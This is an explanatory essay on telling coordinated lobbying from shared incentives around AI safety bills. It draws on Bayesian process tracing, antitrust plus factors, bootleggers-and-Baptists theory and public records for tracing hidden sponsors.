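H₁ and H₂ are the rival explanations, E is the evidence, and P(E | H₁) is the probability of the evidence if H₁ is true. The likelihood ratio is P(E | H₁) divided by P(E | H₂). Multiplying the odds before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after it. For instance, if the starting estimate for H₁ is 5%, the odds are 1 to 19, and evidence with a ratio of 10 changes them to 10 to 19.

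Fairfield and Charman, a political scientist and a physicist, turned the rule into a procedure for qualitative research. The researcher starts by listing specific rival hypotheses instead of comparing a hypothesis with its denial. In their example, police find suspect A's glove at a murder scene. If A is innocent, the glove's presence might be quite likely if the killer was A's bitter former spouse, who could have planted it, but very unlikely if the killer was a stranger, who would have had no access to it. Police therefore can't judge how probable the glove is if A is innocent without first saying who else might have done it. "The opposition was not orchestrated from behind the scenes" is just as vague, because it covers both groups that never spoke to each other and groups that openly planned everything together.

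The explanations must also exclude one another. If two causes may have worked together, the researcher adds the combination as a separate explanation. The researcher then assigns priors, which can be equal or reflect what they already know. Fairfield and Charman also suggest running the analysis with several sets of priors, or publishing the likelihood ratios so that readers can apply their own priors.

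Then the researcher asks how surprising each piece of evidence would be if each rival explanation were true. When the evidence is a statement, the researcher should ask how likely the speaker would be to make it under each explanation. Suppose a company's spokesman denies paying for a coalition. A company that had paid nothing would deny it, but many companies that had paid in secret would too, so the denial has a likelihood ratio close to 1. An admission that embarrasses the speaker is usually better evidence, since people seldom invent stories that make them look bad.

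Finally, Fairfield and Charman convert the ratios to a logarithmic scale:

weight of evidence = 10 × log₁₀(likelihood ratio)

The weight of evidence is measured in decibels, as loudness is. A ratio of 2 is about 3 decibels, a ratio of 10 is 10 decibels and a ratio of 1,000 is 30. The researcher can add these weights instead of multiplying ratios. Fairfield and Charman argue that people judge large differences better on such a scale, because human senses respond to proportional changes. They treat about 30 decibels as decisive and compare it to the difference in loudness between a quiet bedroom and a normal conversation.

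### The procedure applied to a Chilean tax reform

An appendix to the same article, Fairfield and Charman (2017), *Explicit Bayesian Analysis in Qualitative Case Research*, was the first to apply the procedure systematically to a detailed case. The case is from Chile, which in 2005 abolished a tax break for certain shareholders, who belonged to the richest 0.5% of the population. The right-wing opposition held a majority in the Senate and had long defended the tax break, but it voted for abolition during a presidential campaign. Its candidate, Joaquín Lavín, had been blaming the government for inequality, and President Ricardo Lagos responded by publicly challenging the opposition to help abolish the tax break at once. Fairfield had argued earlier that the opposition gave in because it feared losing votes after this challenge.

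The appendix compares Fairfield's explanation with three rivals. Chile's stable political institutions may have encouraged the parties to compromise. Alternatively, the opposition may have followed the material interests of the median voter, the person in the middle of the electorate. Or the opposition's wealthy supporters may have had less to lose by 2005, because a 1998 reform had closed the tax break to new beneficiaries. The table shows, in decibels, how strongly each piece of evidence favours Fairfield's explanation.

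| Evidence | Against stable institutions | Against the median voter | Against wealthy supporters' lower stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier governments dropped the reform because the opposition resisted | 30 | 30 | 3 |
| Lagos and an official credited the challenge | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Talks with business about abolition had failed a few years before | 26 | 26 | 30 |
| An opposition adviser said that legislators feared losing votes | 30 | 0 | 30 |
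| A conservative newspaper reported that Lavín's advisers saw a "trap" | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| An opposition deputy said that the party wanted to protect its candidate | 30 | 29 | 30 |
| Total | 156 | 115 | 133 |

The opposition's earlier resistance shows why each rival explanation needs to be tested separately. Chile's institutions had not changed since the 1990s, so if they produced agreement in 2005, they should have produced it before. But the resistance is only weak evidence against the explanation that shareholders had less at stake by 2005, because it was nearly as likely if their stake had still been large at the time. The failed talks with business were the first strong evidence against that explanation, because business leaders who no longer cared about the tax break would have had little reason to refuse a deal.

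Fairfield and Charman describe the deputy's statement as a smoking gun. They thought it only 5% likely even if Fairfield was right, because politicians rarely admit that their opponents forced them into something, but about a thousand times less likely under the rival explanations. They gave less weight to the statements by Lagos and the official, who had a motive to claim credit. Another deputy had said only that Lavín agreed with the proposal and so the party supported it. This statement was about 50% likely under every explanation, so it had no weight.

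The calculation was run from three sets of priors, and Fairfield's explanation came out almost certain each time. One set represented a sceptic who gave the explanation a prior of 0.0003%, and even this sceptic would have reached 97% after the first four items of evidence.

These results depend on very large ratios, and Fairfield, one of the two people who chose them, had proposed the winning explanation and conducted the interviews. When the two took the evidence in a different order, which should make no difference, some of their figures at first disagreed by several powers of ten. They revised the numbers until the two versions matched. They also tested what would happen if most of the ratios were up to 50 times smaller. With starting odds of about 11,000 to 1 against it, Fairfield's explanation would then end up only as likely as the median-voter explanation. Their sceptic started at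 100,000 to 1 against it, so would have remained unconvinced.

### A worked example with forty groups

Suppose forty groups write to a governor to oppose an AI safety bill, and a reporter wants to know whether they acted separately, as an open coalition, or under the direction of a hidden sponsor. To keep these explanations from overlapping, the reporter puts any campaign that a hidden sponsor directed, even in part, in the third category.

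The reporter finds three clues. Many letters contain identical paragraphs, and all of them arrived in the same week. The reporter also obtains emails in which an organiser invites groups to join the campaign without saying who is paying for it. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| | Separate opposition | Open coalition | Hidden direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
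| Chance of identical paragraphs | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| *Probability after this clue* | *3%* | *77%* | *20%* |
| Chance of letters in the same week | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| *Probability after this clue* | *2%* | *77%* | *21%* |
| Chance of recruiting emails that omit the paymaster | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| *Final probability* | *0.1%* | *24%* | *76%* |

The reporter updates the probabilities by multiplying each one by the matching chance in the next row, then dividing the products by their sum so that the results add up to 100%. After the identical paragraphs, for example, the products are 0.009, 0.225 and 0.06, which add up to 0.294. The third probability is therefore 0.06 divided by 0.294, or about 20%.

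The identical paragraphs nearly rule out separate opposition, because groups that had not planned together would rarely use the same text, though a few might copy it from a published article. But they barely distinguish an open coalition from a hidden sponsor, since both would probably send round a template. The likelihood ratio between those two explanations is only 1.2. An accuser who cites two matching letters as proof of a hidden sponsor has shown little more than that the groups probably had a common source.

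A comparison with "not H" would also mislead here. If the reporter combined separate opposition and an open coalition into "no hidden sponsor", the average chance of identical paragraphs would be 0.26, and the ratio in favour of hidden direction would be 2.3. With only that ratio, a reader couldn't tell that identical paragraphs are very strong evidence against separate opposition but almost no evidence against an open coalition.

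The timing does little, because the legislative calendar gives even separate groups a 60% chance of sending their letters in the same week.

The recruiting emails leave out who is paying for the campaign. An organiser with a secret sponsor has an obvious reason to do this, while one with open funding has little reason to, although some will do so for brevity. The emails are twelve times as probable under hidden direction as under an open coalition, which is enough to make hidden direction the more probable explanation, when before it was the less probable of the two.

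Now suppose another reader sees the same evidence but starts with a prior of 2% for hidden direction and 49% for each of the others. This reader ends at about 0.4% for separate opposition, 63% for an open coalition and 37% for hidden direction. For both readers, the evidence multiplies the odds of hidden direction against an open coalition by 14.4. Anyone who starts above about 3.4% for hidden direction and splits the rest equally will end up thinking it more likely than an open coalition.

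The clues favour hidden direction over separate opposition by about 34 decibels, which passes Fairfield and Charman's threshold for decisive evidence. They favour it over an open coalition by less than 12 decibels. The reporter could safely write that the groups did not act separately, but would need more evidence before writing that a hidden sponsor directed them.

### How the method goes wrong

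A common mistake is to count the same information twice. Suppose the reporter finds a second recruiting email that the organiser copied from the first. Treating it as independent evidence of the same strength would raise the probability of hidden direction from 76% to 97%, although the copy adds almost nothing. The reporter should instead estimate how likely the second email is under each explanation, given the first email. For a copy, that probability is close to 1 under any explanation.

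It can be harder to spot that sources depend on each other when they look different. Fairfield and Charman describe an informant who tells a researcher the same story that appeared in a newspaper seven months earlier. The informant may have got it from the newspaper. Similarly, several outlets may report that critics call an AI policy campaign "coordinated" when every outlet is relying on one person's post. The number of reports then reflects how far the accusation has spread, so a reader weighing the evidence has to count the original sources.

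Searching only for confirming evidence distorts the result even if all the evidence found is genuine. Suppose forty groups each write a letter opposing a bill. That makes 780 possible pairs of letters. If any two unrelated groups have a 1% chance of sharing some striking phrase, about eight pairs will share one by chance. A reporter who publishes the best match and doesn't mention the other pairs will make an ordinary coincidence look remarkable. The reporter should instead decide in advance what counts as a match, read all forty letters and report the total number of matches. The reporter should also look for evidence that would weaken the accusation, such as a group that opposed similar bills years before the alleged sponsor took an interest.

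Accusers sometimes treat missing evidence as proof of concealment, which breaks a rule of probability. If finding a document would make an explanation more likely, searching for it and not finding it must make the explanation less likely. Suppose the reporter searches the organiser's files for an instruction to keep a sponsor's name secret. Such an instruction could exist only under hidden direction, and if there was hidden direction, the search had a 50% chance of finding one. If the search finds nothing, the probability of hidden direction falls from 76% to about 61%. If the search had only a 10% chance of success, the probability would fall to about 74%.

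When evidence that would prove a claim is missing, confidence in the claim should fall further the more often such evidence normally turns up. Mahoney uses an example from Drèze and Sen, who considered whether people in Kerala ate too little. Widespread severe undernutrition would have proved that they did. It was common elsewhere in India but comparatively rare in Kerala, and its rarity there counted heavily against the claim. A gap in the records can support an accusation if the gap needs explaining. If an organiser deleted a month of emails on the day a subpoena arrived, the deletion is new evidence, and the reporter should ask how likely it would be under each explanation.

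The last danger is false precision. The 76% in the example depends on a guess that only 5% of open coalitions would send such emails. If the true figure is 15%, the result falls to 52%, and for the reader who started at 0.02 it falls from 37% to 16%. Fairfield and Charman admit that social scientists have no clear procedure for turning complicated testimony into exact probabilities. They add that giving a range instead of one number only moves the arbitrary choice to the ends of the range. They think explicit numbers are most useful when people disagree, because people can then see whether they differ over priors, a source's honesty or the strength of a particular clue.

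### The dispute over Bayesian process tracing

Some political scientists doubt that explicit calculation improves on careful judgement. In *Updating Bayesian(s)*, Zaks (2020) examined four claims made by the method's supporters: that it lets researchers draw sound conclusions while moving back and forth between theory and evidence, makes the order of the evidence irrelevant, deals fully with rival explanations and guards against confirmation bias. Zaks found the method useful for research that moves back and forth in this way, but concluded that in its current state it "introduces more bias than it corrects for" in many respects.

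Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021), in *Understanding Bayesianism*, replied that much of this criticism came from misunderstandings. One disputed point was the requirement that explanations exclude one another, since real events often have several causes. Bennett and colleagues answered that the explanations must exclude one another, but the causes need not. For example, "only Adam did it", "only Bertrand did it" and "they did it together" are three mutually exclusive explanations involving two suspects. In a supplement, they added that Bayes' rule holds universally because it only rearranges the basic rule for the probability that two things are both true.

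In *Return to the Scene of the Crime*, Zaks (2022) responded by trying the method on that murder. A witness saw a car like Adam's near the scene, and a receipt placed Bertrand at a restaurant elsewhere. Bertrand had also left the victim a voicemail asking for some papers to be dropped off near where the victim died. Zaks gave each explanation an equal prior, followed the published advice on likelihoods as closely as possible, and got a 92% probability that the two men had plotted together, even though there was no evidence that they had ever met.

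That is a serious warning for anyone investigating a supposed plot, but much of the result comes from the equal priors, which gave a specific conspiracy between two men a one-in-three chance before any evidence came in. If the conspiracy starts at 2% and the other explanations share the rest equally, the same clues raise it to only about 33%. The rest of the problem comes from the voicemail, which Zaks judged twelve times as likely if the men had plotted together as if Adam had acted alone. Zaks pointed out that this judgement depended on facts nobody had checked, such as whether Bertrand often sent the victim on such errands.

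Bennett and colleagues are right about the mathematics, but people can still put bad numbers into a correct formula. Fairfield and Charman themselves reported that a day or two of intensive training was not enough, and that students' reasoning might get worse before it improved. Zaks also doubted that reviewers would know the method well enough to catch bad choices, and newspaper readers are even less likely to. Guidance has improved since the dispute began. In *A Seminal Achievement*, Bennett (2022) welcomed Fairfield and Charman's later book as the first comprehensive approach to the subject, though Bennett had been their co-author in the dispute.

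The recruiting emails in the forty-group example also have a ratio of twelve, and they provide nearly all the evidence against an open coalition. The reporter could test that ratio by collecting similar emails from sixty coalitions that disclose their funders elsewhere. If three of the coalitions leave out who is paying, the guess of 5% was reasonable. If twenty do, the ratio falls below two and the probability of hidden direction drops from 76% to about 32%.

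## How to tell coordination from shared incentives

In the forty-group example, the identical paragraphs almost ruled out independent opposition. Real disputes often lack such clear evidence. A dozen companies may attack the same clause of a bill in the same month, each in its own words, and an observer has to judge whether they coordinated or had the same reason to object.

### Reaching the same position without a plan

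Groups most often oppose the same measure because it would cost each of them money, which gives them convergent incentives. If a bill makes the developers of large AI models liable for disasters, each developer can see from the text that it will pay more for testing, lawyers and insurance. Its investors can see this too, and start-ups that rent its models can expect higher prices.

Shared information has a similar effect. A law firm may send a memo about the bill to all its clients, or a well-known engineer may publish a critique that everyone in the industry reads. People who have never met will then make the same arguments in their letters. Smaller groups also imitate larger ones. A trade association with one policy employee can't analyse every bill, so it may adopt a larger association's position.

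The claim that opponents shared the same incentives can be as lazy as the claim that someone organised them, so it needs testing too. If the bill's costs explain the opposition, companies it exempts should object less than those it covers, and the covered companies should soften their opposition when legislators remove those costs. If opponents took their arguments from a published critique, those arguments should have been rare before it appeared. If some organisations imitated another, they should have acted after it and added few reasons of their own.

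### Bootleggers and Baptists

People with moral reasons and people with commercial ones can also support the same policy. In 1983 Bruce Yandle, an economist who was then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, described this pattern in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, which gave it its usual name. Baptists campaigned for laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they disapproved of drinking. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted the same laws because the laws shut down their legal competition. Yandle observed that both groups gained, and that regulators were content because the law was easy to administer.

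In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle wrote that the Baptists make the moral case in public and the bootleggers put some of their expected profits into politics. The two groups can do this without speaking to each other.

Investigators can examine the details of a rule, because commercial supporters care about them. Bootleggers favoured a ban on Sunday sales, but they would have lost customers under a ban on Sunday drinking. Yandle's best illustration is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required new coal-fired power plants to install costly scrubbers even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Most environmental groups welcomed the rule. Interests tied to high-sulphur coal in the eastern states also welcomed it, because it removed much of the advantage of cleaner western coal.

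The theory also fits opposition to rules, and *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018) applies it to deregulation. Among opponents of an AI bill, the Baptists might be professors who fear for open research, and the bootlegger a company that would face liability. On the other side, David Sacks, in his accusation against Anthropic, treats the company as a bootlegger that profits from other people's fears.

Suppose legislators exempt academic research from the bill but leave the liability clause alone. The professors' opposition should soften while the company's stays the same. If the professors begin to attack the liability clause, which they had never mentioned, an investigator has good reason to ask who has been talking to them.

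Matching interests don't prove that groups acted independently, however. A company has an obvious reason to fund a respected group that already supports its position, and Yandle's reading list includes a 1990 paper by J.F. Shogren called "The Optimal Subsidization of Baptists by Bootleggers". Sometimes the bootleggers make the moral argument themselves. When members of Congress from oil-producing areas challenged a subsidy for corn ethanol, the corn growers' association began to promote ethanol as a remedy for global warming.

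### Patterns that nobody designed

Literature of Liberty's *Invisible Hand Explanations of Society* (1982) opens with the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that when we see things or people in a well-ordered arrangement, "we instinctively assume that someone has intentionally placed them in that way". An invisible-hand explanation, which the philosopher Robert Nozick named after Adam Smith's phrase, instead shows how people could have produced a pattern that looks designed without having that pattern in mind.

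Nozick (1994), in *Invisible-Hand Explanations*, describes two processes that can produce patterns that look orchestrated. In filtering, something removes whatever does not fit. Opponents of a bill may start with fifty objections, but legislators' aides ignore most of them, reporters quote only a few, and lobbyists stop using the ones that get no response. A month later, every letter makes the same few objections. In an equilibrium process, everyone adjusts to their neighbours and the adjustments add up. For example, one association may oppose the bill, a second may follow because some companies belong to both, and a third may then join them because it is the only one still silent.

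Accusations of orchestration are what Nozick calls hidden-hand explanations, which trace apparently unrelated events to a deliberate design. He contrasts them with invisible-hand explanations. Ullmann-Margalit (1997), in *The Invisible Hand and the Cunning of Reason*, divides invisible-hand explanations into aggregative models, in which many separate choices add up to a pattern, and evolutionary ones, in which a pattern lasts because it works. Sometimes a pattern needs both a hidden-hand and an invisible-hand explanation. A slogan might start in a consultant's memo and then spread because people find it persuasive. The memo would explain where the slogan came from, but not why hundreds of people repeat it.

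Nozick also sketched how a coordinated elite could arise without a plan. Wealthy parents send their children to the same schools, and the children marry and hire people like themselves. They discuss public matters that concern them all, and eventually set up organisations to approach officials together. By then they do coordinate, although nobody set out to create a ruling class. AI investors who fund one another's companies could have formed a network this way, and so could effective altruists who work at neighbouring non-profits. Such a network would produce links like those Wang traced among supporters of the July 2026 open letter, whether or not its members planned the letter together.

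### Conscious parallelism

Antitrust judges have faced the same problem for most of a century. An American company acting alone can generally set its prices as high as it likes, but if it agrees on prices with its competitors, its executives can go to prison. Judges therefore have to decide whether similar prices came from an agreement.

Page (2007), in *Communication and Concerted Action*, recounts an example from the economist Dennis Carlton and two co-authors. Two petrol stations stand at the same junction in a small town, with their prices on large signs. If one owner cuts the price, the other will match it at once, so both earn less and neither gains customers, which leaves neither with a reason to cut. If one owner raises the price, the other can briefly take all the business, but does better to follow because the first will soon lower the price again. Both can end up charging what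 a monopolist would charge, even if they have never spoken.

Lawyers call it conscious parallelism when each firm decides alone but takes account of how its rivals will respond. The legal scholar Donald Turner argued against treating it as an illegal agreement, because a court can't sensibly order a company to ignore its competitors. Richard Posner, then a law professor, thought it should sometimes be illegal, since the firms choose to keep their prices high. Courts have agreed with Turner that parallel pricing is not in itself unlawful.

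*Plus Factors and Agreement in Antitrust Law* (Kovacic, Marshall and colleagues, 2011) traces the rule through several U.S. Supreme Court cases. In *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), a suburban cinema in Baltimore sued film distributors that had all refused to supply it with first-run films. Each distributor had its own reason to prefer downtown cinemas, which drew larger audiences. The justices upheld a verdict for the distributors and wrote that conscious parallelism had not "read conspiracy out of the Sherman Act entirely".

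*Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) applied the same idea to the start of a lawsuit. Telephone customers alleged that regional phone companies had agreed to stay out of one another's territories and to obstruct newcomers. The Supreme Court held that parallel conduct and "a bare assertion of conspiracy" were not enough for the case to proceed to the costly exchange of documents. In *Matsushita* (1986), the Court had already held that conduct as consistent with lawful competition as with conspiracy (a likelihood ratio of about 1) does not by itself support an inference of conspiracy.

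Courts also have reasons for caution that don't apply to other people. Kovacic and colleagues explain that judges demand strong evidence partly because losing defendants must pay private plaintiffs three times their damages. An accusation may therefore fail in court and still be probably true. They express the trade-off with a formula. If *h*₁ is the harm of condemning an innocent party and *h*₂ the harm of clearing a guilty one, a court should find against the defendant only when the probability of guilt is above:

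1 / (1 + *h*₂/*h*₁)

A newspaper that considers a false accusation of secret sponsorship nine times as harmful as missing a real case should be 90% sure before publishing the accusation. A legislator's aide can be much less sure before asking a coalition who funds it, because asking does little harm if the suspicion is wrong.

### What plus factors add

A plus factor is evidence beyond parallel conduct that points to an agreement. For example, a firm may do something that would lose it money unless its rivals did the same, or give a false reason for a suspicious decision. Kovacic and colleagues complain that judges rarely explain why one factor should count for more than another. Their own classification starts from the tasks a cartel (a group of firms that secretly fix prices) must perform. They list eight tasks, four of which have counterparts in lobbying.

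Members of a cartel first have to communicate and monitor one another. If a company knows what its rival charged each customer last quarter, it probably learned this from the rival, which had no reason to reveal it unless the two were colluding. Members may also need to settle accounts with one another. When the French company Rhône-Poulenc sold less than its agreed share of vitamins, its partners Roche and BASF bought vitamins from it to make up the difference.

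Cartels have to enforce their own agreements, because no court will enforce an illegal one. In the early twentieth century they often made members deposit money that they would lose if they cheated, though modern cartels seem to rely more on monitoring. A cartel may also have to change incentives inside each company, because sales staff rewarded for winning customers will undercut the agreed price. In 1989 the heads of the vitamin divisions at Roche, BASF and Rhône-Poulenc agreed on a policy of "price before volume".

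Kovacic and colleagues rank the factors by likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a factor is among cartels than among honest firms. Suppose 15% of cartels adopt "price before volume" but only 0.1% of honest firms do. The ratio is 150, which would raise a 25% starting probability of a cartel to 98%. Stable market shares might be more common among cartels but still be weaker evidence. If they appear in two-thirds of cartels and a fifth of honest markets, the ratio is only 3.3, which would raise the same 25% to about 53%.

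Some antitrust economists call the strongest signs of coordination "super plus factors". If the starting odds are even, one sign that is 10 times as likely under coordination as under shared incentives raises the probability of coordination above 90%. If the signs are independent, passing 90% with weaker ones takes two that are each 4 times as likely under coordination, three that are 3 times as likely, or four that are twice as likely.

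These figures are illustrations, and Kovacic and colleagues doubt that anyone could calculate real ones from past cases. Those cases include only cartels that the authorities caught, and provide no information about honest firms. The ratio for a factor also depends on the industry. Stable production shares are weak evidence of collusion among makers of linerboard, the outer layer of cardboard boxes, because their machines run day and night at a single speed.

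### Reading the clues together

In *Continental Ore* (1962), the Supreme Court told judges and juries to consider the evidence of a conspiracy as a whole. Leslie (2021), in *The Probative Synergy of Plus Factors in Price-Fixing Litigation*, argues that lower courts often ignore this instruction and dismiss each clue in turn because it does not prove a conspiracy "standing alone". In 2001, for example, a federal judge held that a defendant's informal contacts and membership of a lobbying group showed only an opportunity to conspire, and so were not a plus factor. Leslie replies that an opportunity is still evidence, even if it can't prove a conspiracy by itself.

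Kovacic and colleagues' numbers support this objection. Four independent clues, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, raise the probability of a conspiracy from 50% to 94%. A judge who discards each clue as too weak by itself will still be at 50% after hearing all four.

Leslie also argues that clues can strengthen one another, an effect Leslie calls "probative synergy". For instance, meetings between rivals are more suspicious if the participants tried to hide them. But clues from one source, such as a shared template, count only once. By Leslie's count, the recognised factors allow billions of combinations, so a determined accuser has many to choose from.

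In *Antitrust's Interdependence Paradox* (2025), Leslie argues that courts make price fixing hardest to prove in markets with only a few firms, where it is easiest and most likely. Judges often discount evidence of price fixing in these markets because the firms could have followed one another's prices without conspiring. Leslie points out that the firms still gain from talking, because they can negotiate, punish cheats and avoid misunderstandings. Kovacic and colleagues give the example of Roche and BASF, which were the only makers of one grade of vitamin A in the 1990s but still needed an explicit agreement to raise its price to a monopoly level.

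Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, so the same caution applies to them. Their shared costs could explain why they all oppose a bill, but would also give them a reason to divide up the work of defeating it.

### The factors translated into lobbying

Each sign in the table has a counterpart in price fixing or in the wider law on copying. Each also has an ordinary explanation that an investigator should rule out.

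| Sign | Why it suggests coordination | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A group acts against its mission or its members' interests | Someone may be rewarding it for its position | Another clause harms its members, or its leaders misread the bill |
| Opponents of the bill pay one another | The money may compensate a group for taking part | The payments are membership dues, or began before the bill |
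| Letters contain the same unusual error | Independent writers seldom make the same rare mistake | The writers relied on the same article or an old draft |
| Several groups suddenly reverse their positions together | Separate groups seldom change their minds on the same day | An amendment or a news event affected them all |
| A group that breaks ranks loses its funding or membership | Someone may be enforcing a common position | The funder had already planned to leave |
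| A group starts rewarding staff for work on a bill outside its usual field | An outside sponsor may have changed its priorities | The group has decided to expand |

A group acting against its own interests can be strong evidence of coordination. If a charity for victims of AI-generated abuse opposed a bill that would let victims sue, an investigator would want to know why. But a sponsor can avoid creating this evidence by choosing allies with real grievances, as Philip Morris did in Massachusetts.

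A sudden joint reversal suggests coordination most strongly when nothing else explains it. In *Twombly*, the Supreme Court accepted that "complex and historically unprecedented changes" in pricing could support an inference of conspiracy if several competitors made them at the same time for no other apparent reason. An investigator who sees five groups turn against a bill in the same week should first check whether its text changed that week.

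A bill's author can also test whether opponents have agreed to act together. Kovacic and colleagues note that large buyers resist high prices by offering individual sellers special deals. If all the sellers keep turning down profitable business, they have probably agreed to do so. Similarly, the bill's author could offer to exempt small companies. If small companies that had complained only about the bill's cost still oppose it, they may have committed themselves to larger allies. But they may also fear that a future legislature will remove the exemption.

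Shared errors are better evidence of copying than shared accurate claims. Two people who read a bill correctly will describe it in much the same way, but there are many ways to get it wrong. Scholars of old manuscripts use shared errors to work out which copies descend from the same source.

Suppose one reader in a hundred would misstate a penalty in a particular way. Two readers working separately would both make that error one time in 10,000. If both had copied from a third person, they would share the error whenever that person made it, which is one time in a hundred. The shared error is therefore a hundred times as likely if they had a common source. But if nine readers in ten get the penalty right, a shared correct statement is only about 1.1 times as likely with a common source (0.9 divided by 0.81).

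Even a striking shared error shows only that the writers had a common source, which may have been public. Jacobin, for example, charged that critics of SB 1047 argued against versions of the bill that did not exist. If a mistaken claim matches an early draft, each critic could have taken it from there. A mistake that appears in no draft or published article would be better evidence of a private template. An investigator should look for the earliest source of the error and then find out who had access to that source.

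### Where the comparison with cartels fails

Price fixing is a crime, so firms that do it have a strong reason to hide their contact. Leslie describes conspirators who used code names, met in out-of-the-way places and set up fake trade associations to explain why they were together. People who oppose a bill, however, can lawfully meet, exchange drafts and plan a campaign, and they often announce doing so. Contact between them is evidence of an open coalition rather than separate efforts, but it is weak evidence that anyone concealed a sponsor.

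Some of the strongest evidence of a cartel is much weaker evidence of a conspiracy among lobbyists. A company has no honest reason to give a rival its confidential sales figures, but lobbyists routinely tell their allies how a senator plans to vote. Allies also commonly pay each other, for example through membership dues. An investigator who assumed that sharing information and making payments were as rare among honest lobbyists as among honest competitors would often mistake ordinary lobbying for conspiracy.

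Campaigners keep their strategy confidential because they don't want their opponents to prepare for it. A private strategy call is therefore poor evidence that someone was secretly directing the campaign. The call is better evidence if the people on it discussed how to keep a funder's name out of the campaign, or who should sign a letter that the funder had written.

Cartel members are also tempted to cheat, since a firm that undercuts the agreed price can take its partners' customers. A company that opposes a bill is more likely to leave the work to others, because it will benefit from a veto whether or not it helped. It may also drop its opposition in return for an exemption. If its allies then expel it from their association, they had probably expected it to stick to a shared position. The expulsion is evidence of an agreement, but the agreement may have been public all along.

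### Hub-and-spoke arrangements

Groups can follow a common plan without speaking to one another if they all deal with the same intermediary. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement. A leading example is *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), in which the manager of two Texas cinema chains wrote to eight film distributors asking them to impose restrictions on cheaper cinemas. The letter named all eight as recipients, so each distributor knew that its competitors had received the same request. The distributors largely complied.

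The Supreme Court held, in a passage that Kovacic and colleagues quote, that it was enough that the distributors had joined the scheme "knowing that concerted action was contemplated or invited", without proof that they had spoken to one another. This knowledge connected the spokes, and lawyers call such a connection the rim of the wheel. There was no rim in *Kotteakos v. United States* (1946), where a broker had arranged fraudulent loans for several groups of borrowers who mostly had no connection with one another. The justices held that this was several conspiracies, not one.

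In lobbying, the hub may be a funder, a consultant or a trade association. If it works publicly, as the super PAC Leading the Future does for its main backers, the arrangement is an open coalition. But a funder could also secretly pay ten charities to oppose a bill without telling any of them about the others. One sponsor would then be directing the campaign, even though the charities had no agreement with one another.

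Coordination is hard to detect when a central hub organizes charities that don't communicate with one another. The charities can truthfully deny that they coordinated with one another, and a search for messages between them will find nothing. An investigator has to examine each charity's dealings with the hub, such as its grants, its contracts with consultants and the earlier drafts of its letters.

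A shared funder may have chosen groups that already agreed with it. An investigator can compare the funder's grantees with similar groups it doesn't fund. Suppose 18 of a foundation's 20 grantees oppose a bill. If 17 of 20 similar groups without grants also oppose it, the funding explains very little. If only 5 do, either the foundation's influence or its choice of grantees could explain the difference, and the grantees' earlier statements can help show which.

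## How to trace money, messages and undisclosed sponsors

An investigator who suspects that one funder or consultant is behind several groups should start with free public records, and may find the answer in an afternoon. Government emails, web data, court files and private sources take more work. The table lists these sources in roughly the order an investigator would try them.

| Record | What it can prove | What it leaves out | When it appears |
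|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying registers | Who hired which lobbyists, and usually which bills they worked on | Often which side they took, and what they told officials | Weeks after each quarter |
| Election filings | Who gave to a super PAC and how it spent the money | The donors behind any non-profit that gave | Large ad purchases within days, donors weeks or months later |
| Non-profit tax returns | Grants to other groups, and the largest contractors | Most donors' names | Up to two years after a payment |
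| Advertising libraries | What an advertiser told each audience, and roughly what it spent | Who funds the advertiser | Within days |
| Public-records requests | Contact between officials and lobbyists | Messages between private allies | Weeks to years after the request |
| Web and link data | That separate accounts or sites share an operator | Usually, who paid the operator | At once, unless someone deletes it |
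| Court discovery | Internal plans, contracts and payments | Matters outside the lawsuit, and sealed files | Often years later |
| Insiders | What people were told or instructed to do | Whatever the source doesn't know or won't reveal | At any time |

### What each record can miss

Lobbying registers show how active a company was. OpenAI spent about $3 million on lobbying in 2025, up from $1.76 million in 2024, according to Wilkins's *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed*. Such totals don't show how much was spent on any one bill. Federal law exposes some sponsors of coalitions. A coalition's lobbying report normally has to name any organisation that gives it more than $5,000 in a quarter for lobbying and also helps to plan or supervise the work. The rule doesn't cover a sponsor that pays only for advertisements or for letters from the public.

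Super PACs report large advertising purchases almost immediately but list their donors only in periodic reports. A donation made in the last three weeks before a general election may not become public until a month after the vote. Building the Future, a super PAC that supports candidates who favour data centers, began advertising in mid-October 2026. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in a database of corporate election spending, lists $2.5 million of spending by this committee but no income; the donors' names had not yet appeared.

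A non-profit's annual tax return, Form 990, lists its larger grants and its five highest-paid contractors above $100,000. It can show that a foundation funded a campaign group, or that a campaign group hired a public relations firm. But with the usual extension, a group that pays a consultant in January 2026 may not have to file the relevant return until November 2027. If a company gives directly to a 501(c)(4) group, there may be no public record of the gift, because the group doesn't have to name its donors publicly and the company's tax return is confidential.

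Public-records laws have gaps too. The federal Freedom of Information Act does not cover Congress, and California's Public Records Act exempts correspondence with the governor's office. Someone investigating a veto may be unable to get the most important letters unless the senders publish them.

Web data can identify an operator without identifying its client. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* (November 2026) described more than 400 accounts that posed as ordinary people, mostly Americans. For a year the accounts had sided with the chipmaker Nvidia in arguments about selling AI chips to China. When a newspaper published a damaging report about Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, six accounts defended him in nearly the same words. The accounts also supported one side in Sudan's civil war, which suggests that their operator had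 several clients. Model Republic traced the network to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have closed. Nvidia said it had tried to find out who was behind the accounts and failed. The company benefited from the posts, but that does not show that it paid for them.

Court cases have produced the best documents, as they did against the railroads and the cigarette makers, but someone first needs grounds to sue or prosecute. In September 2024 American prosecutors alleged that a Russian influence operation had tricked right-wing commentators into working for it (Suderman and Swenson, 2024, *Right-wing social media influencers were duped*). If the prosecutors were right, a reporter could have interviewed every commentator without learning who the sponsor was. Companies can also use discovery. OpenAI has subpoenaed several small advocacy groups, which it suspects of taking money from its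 competitors (The Decoder, *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*).

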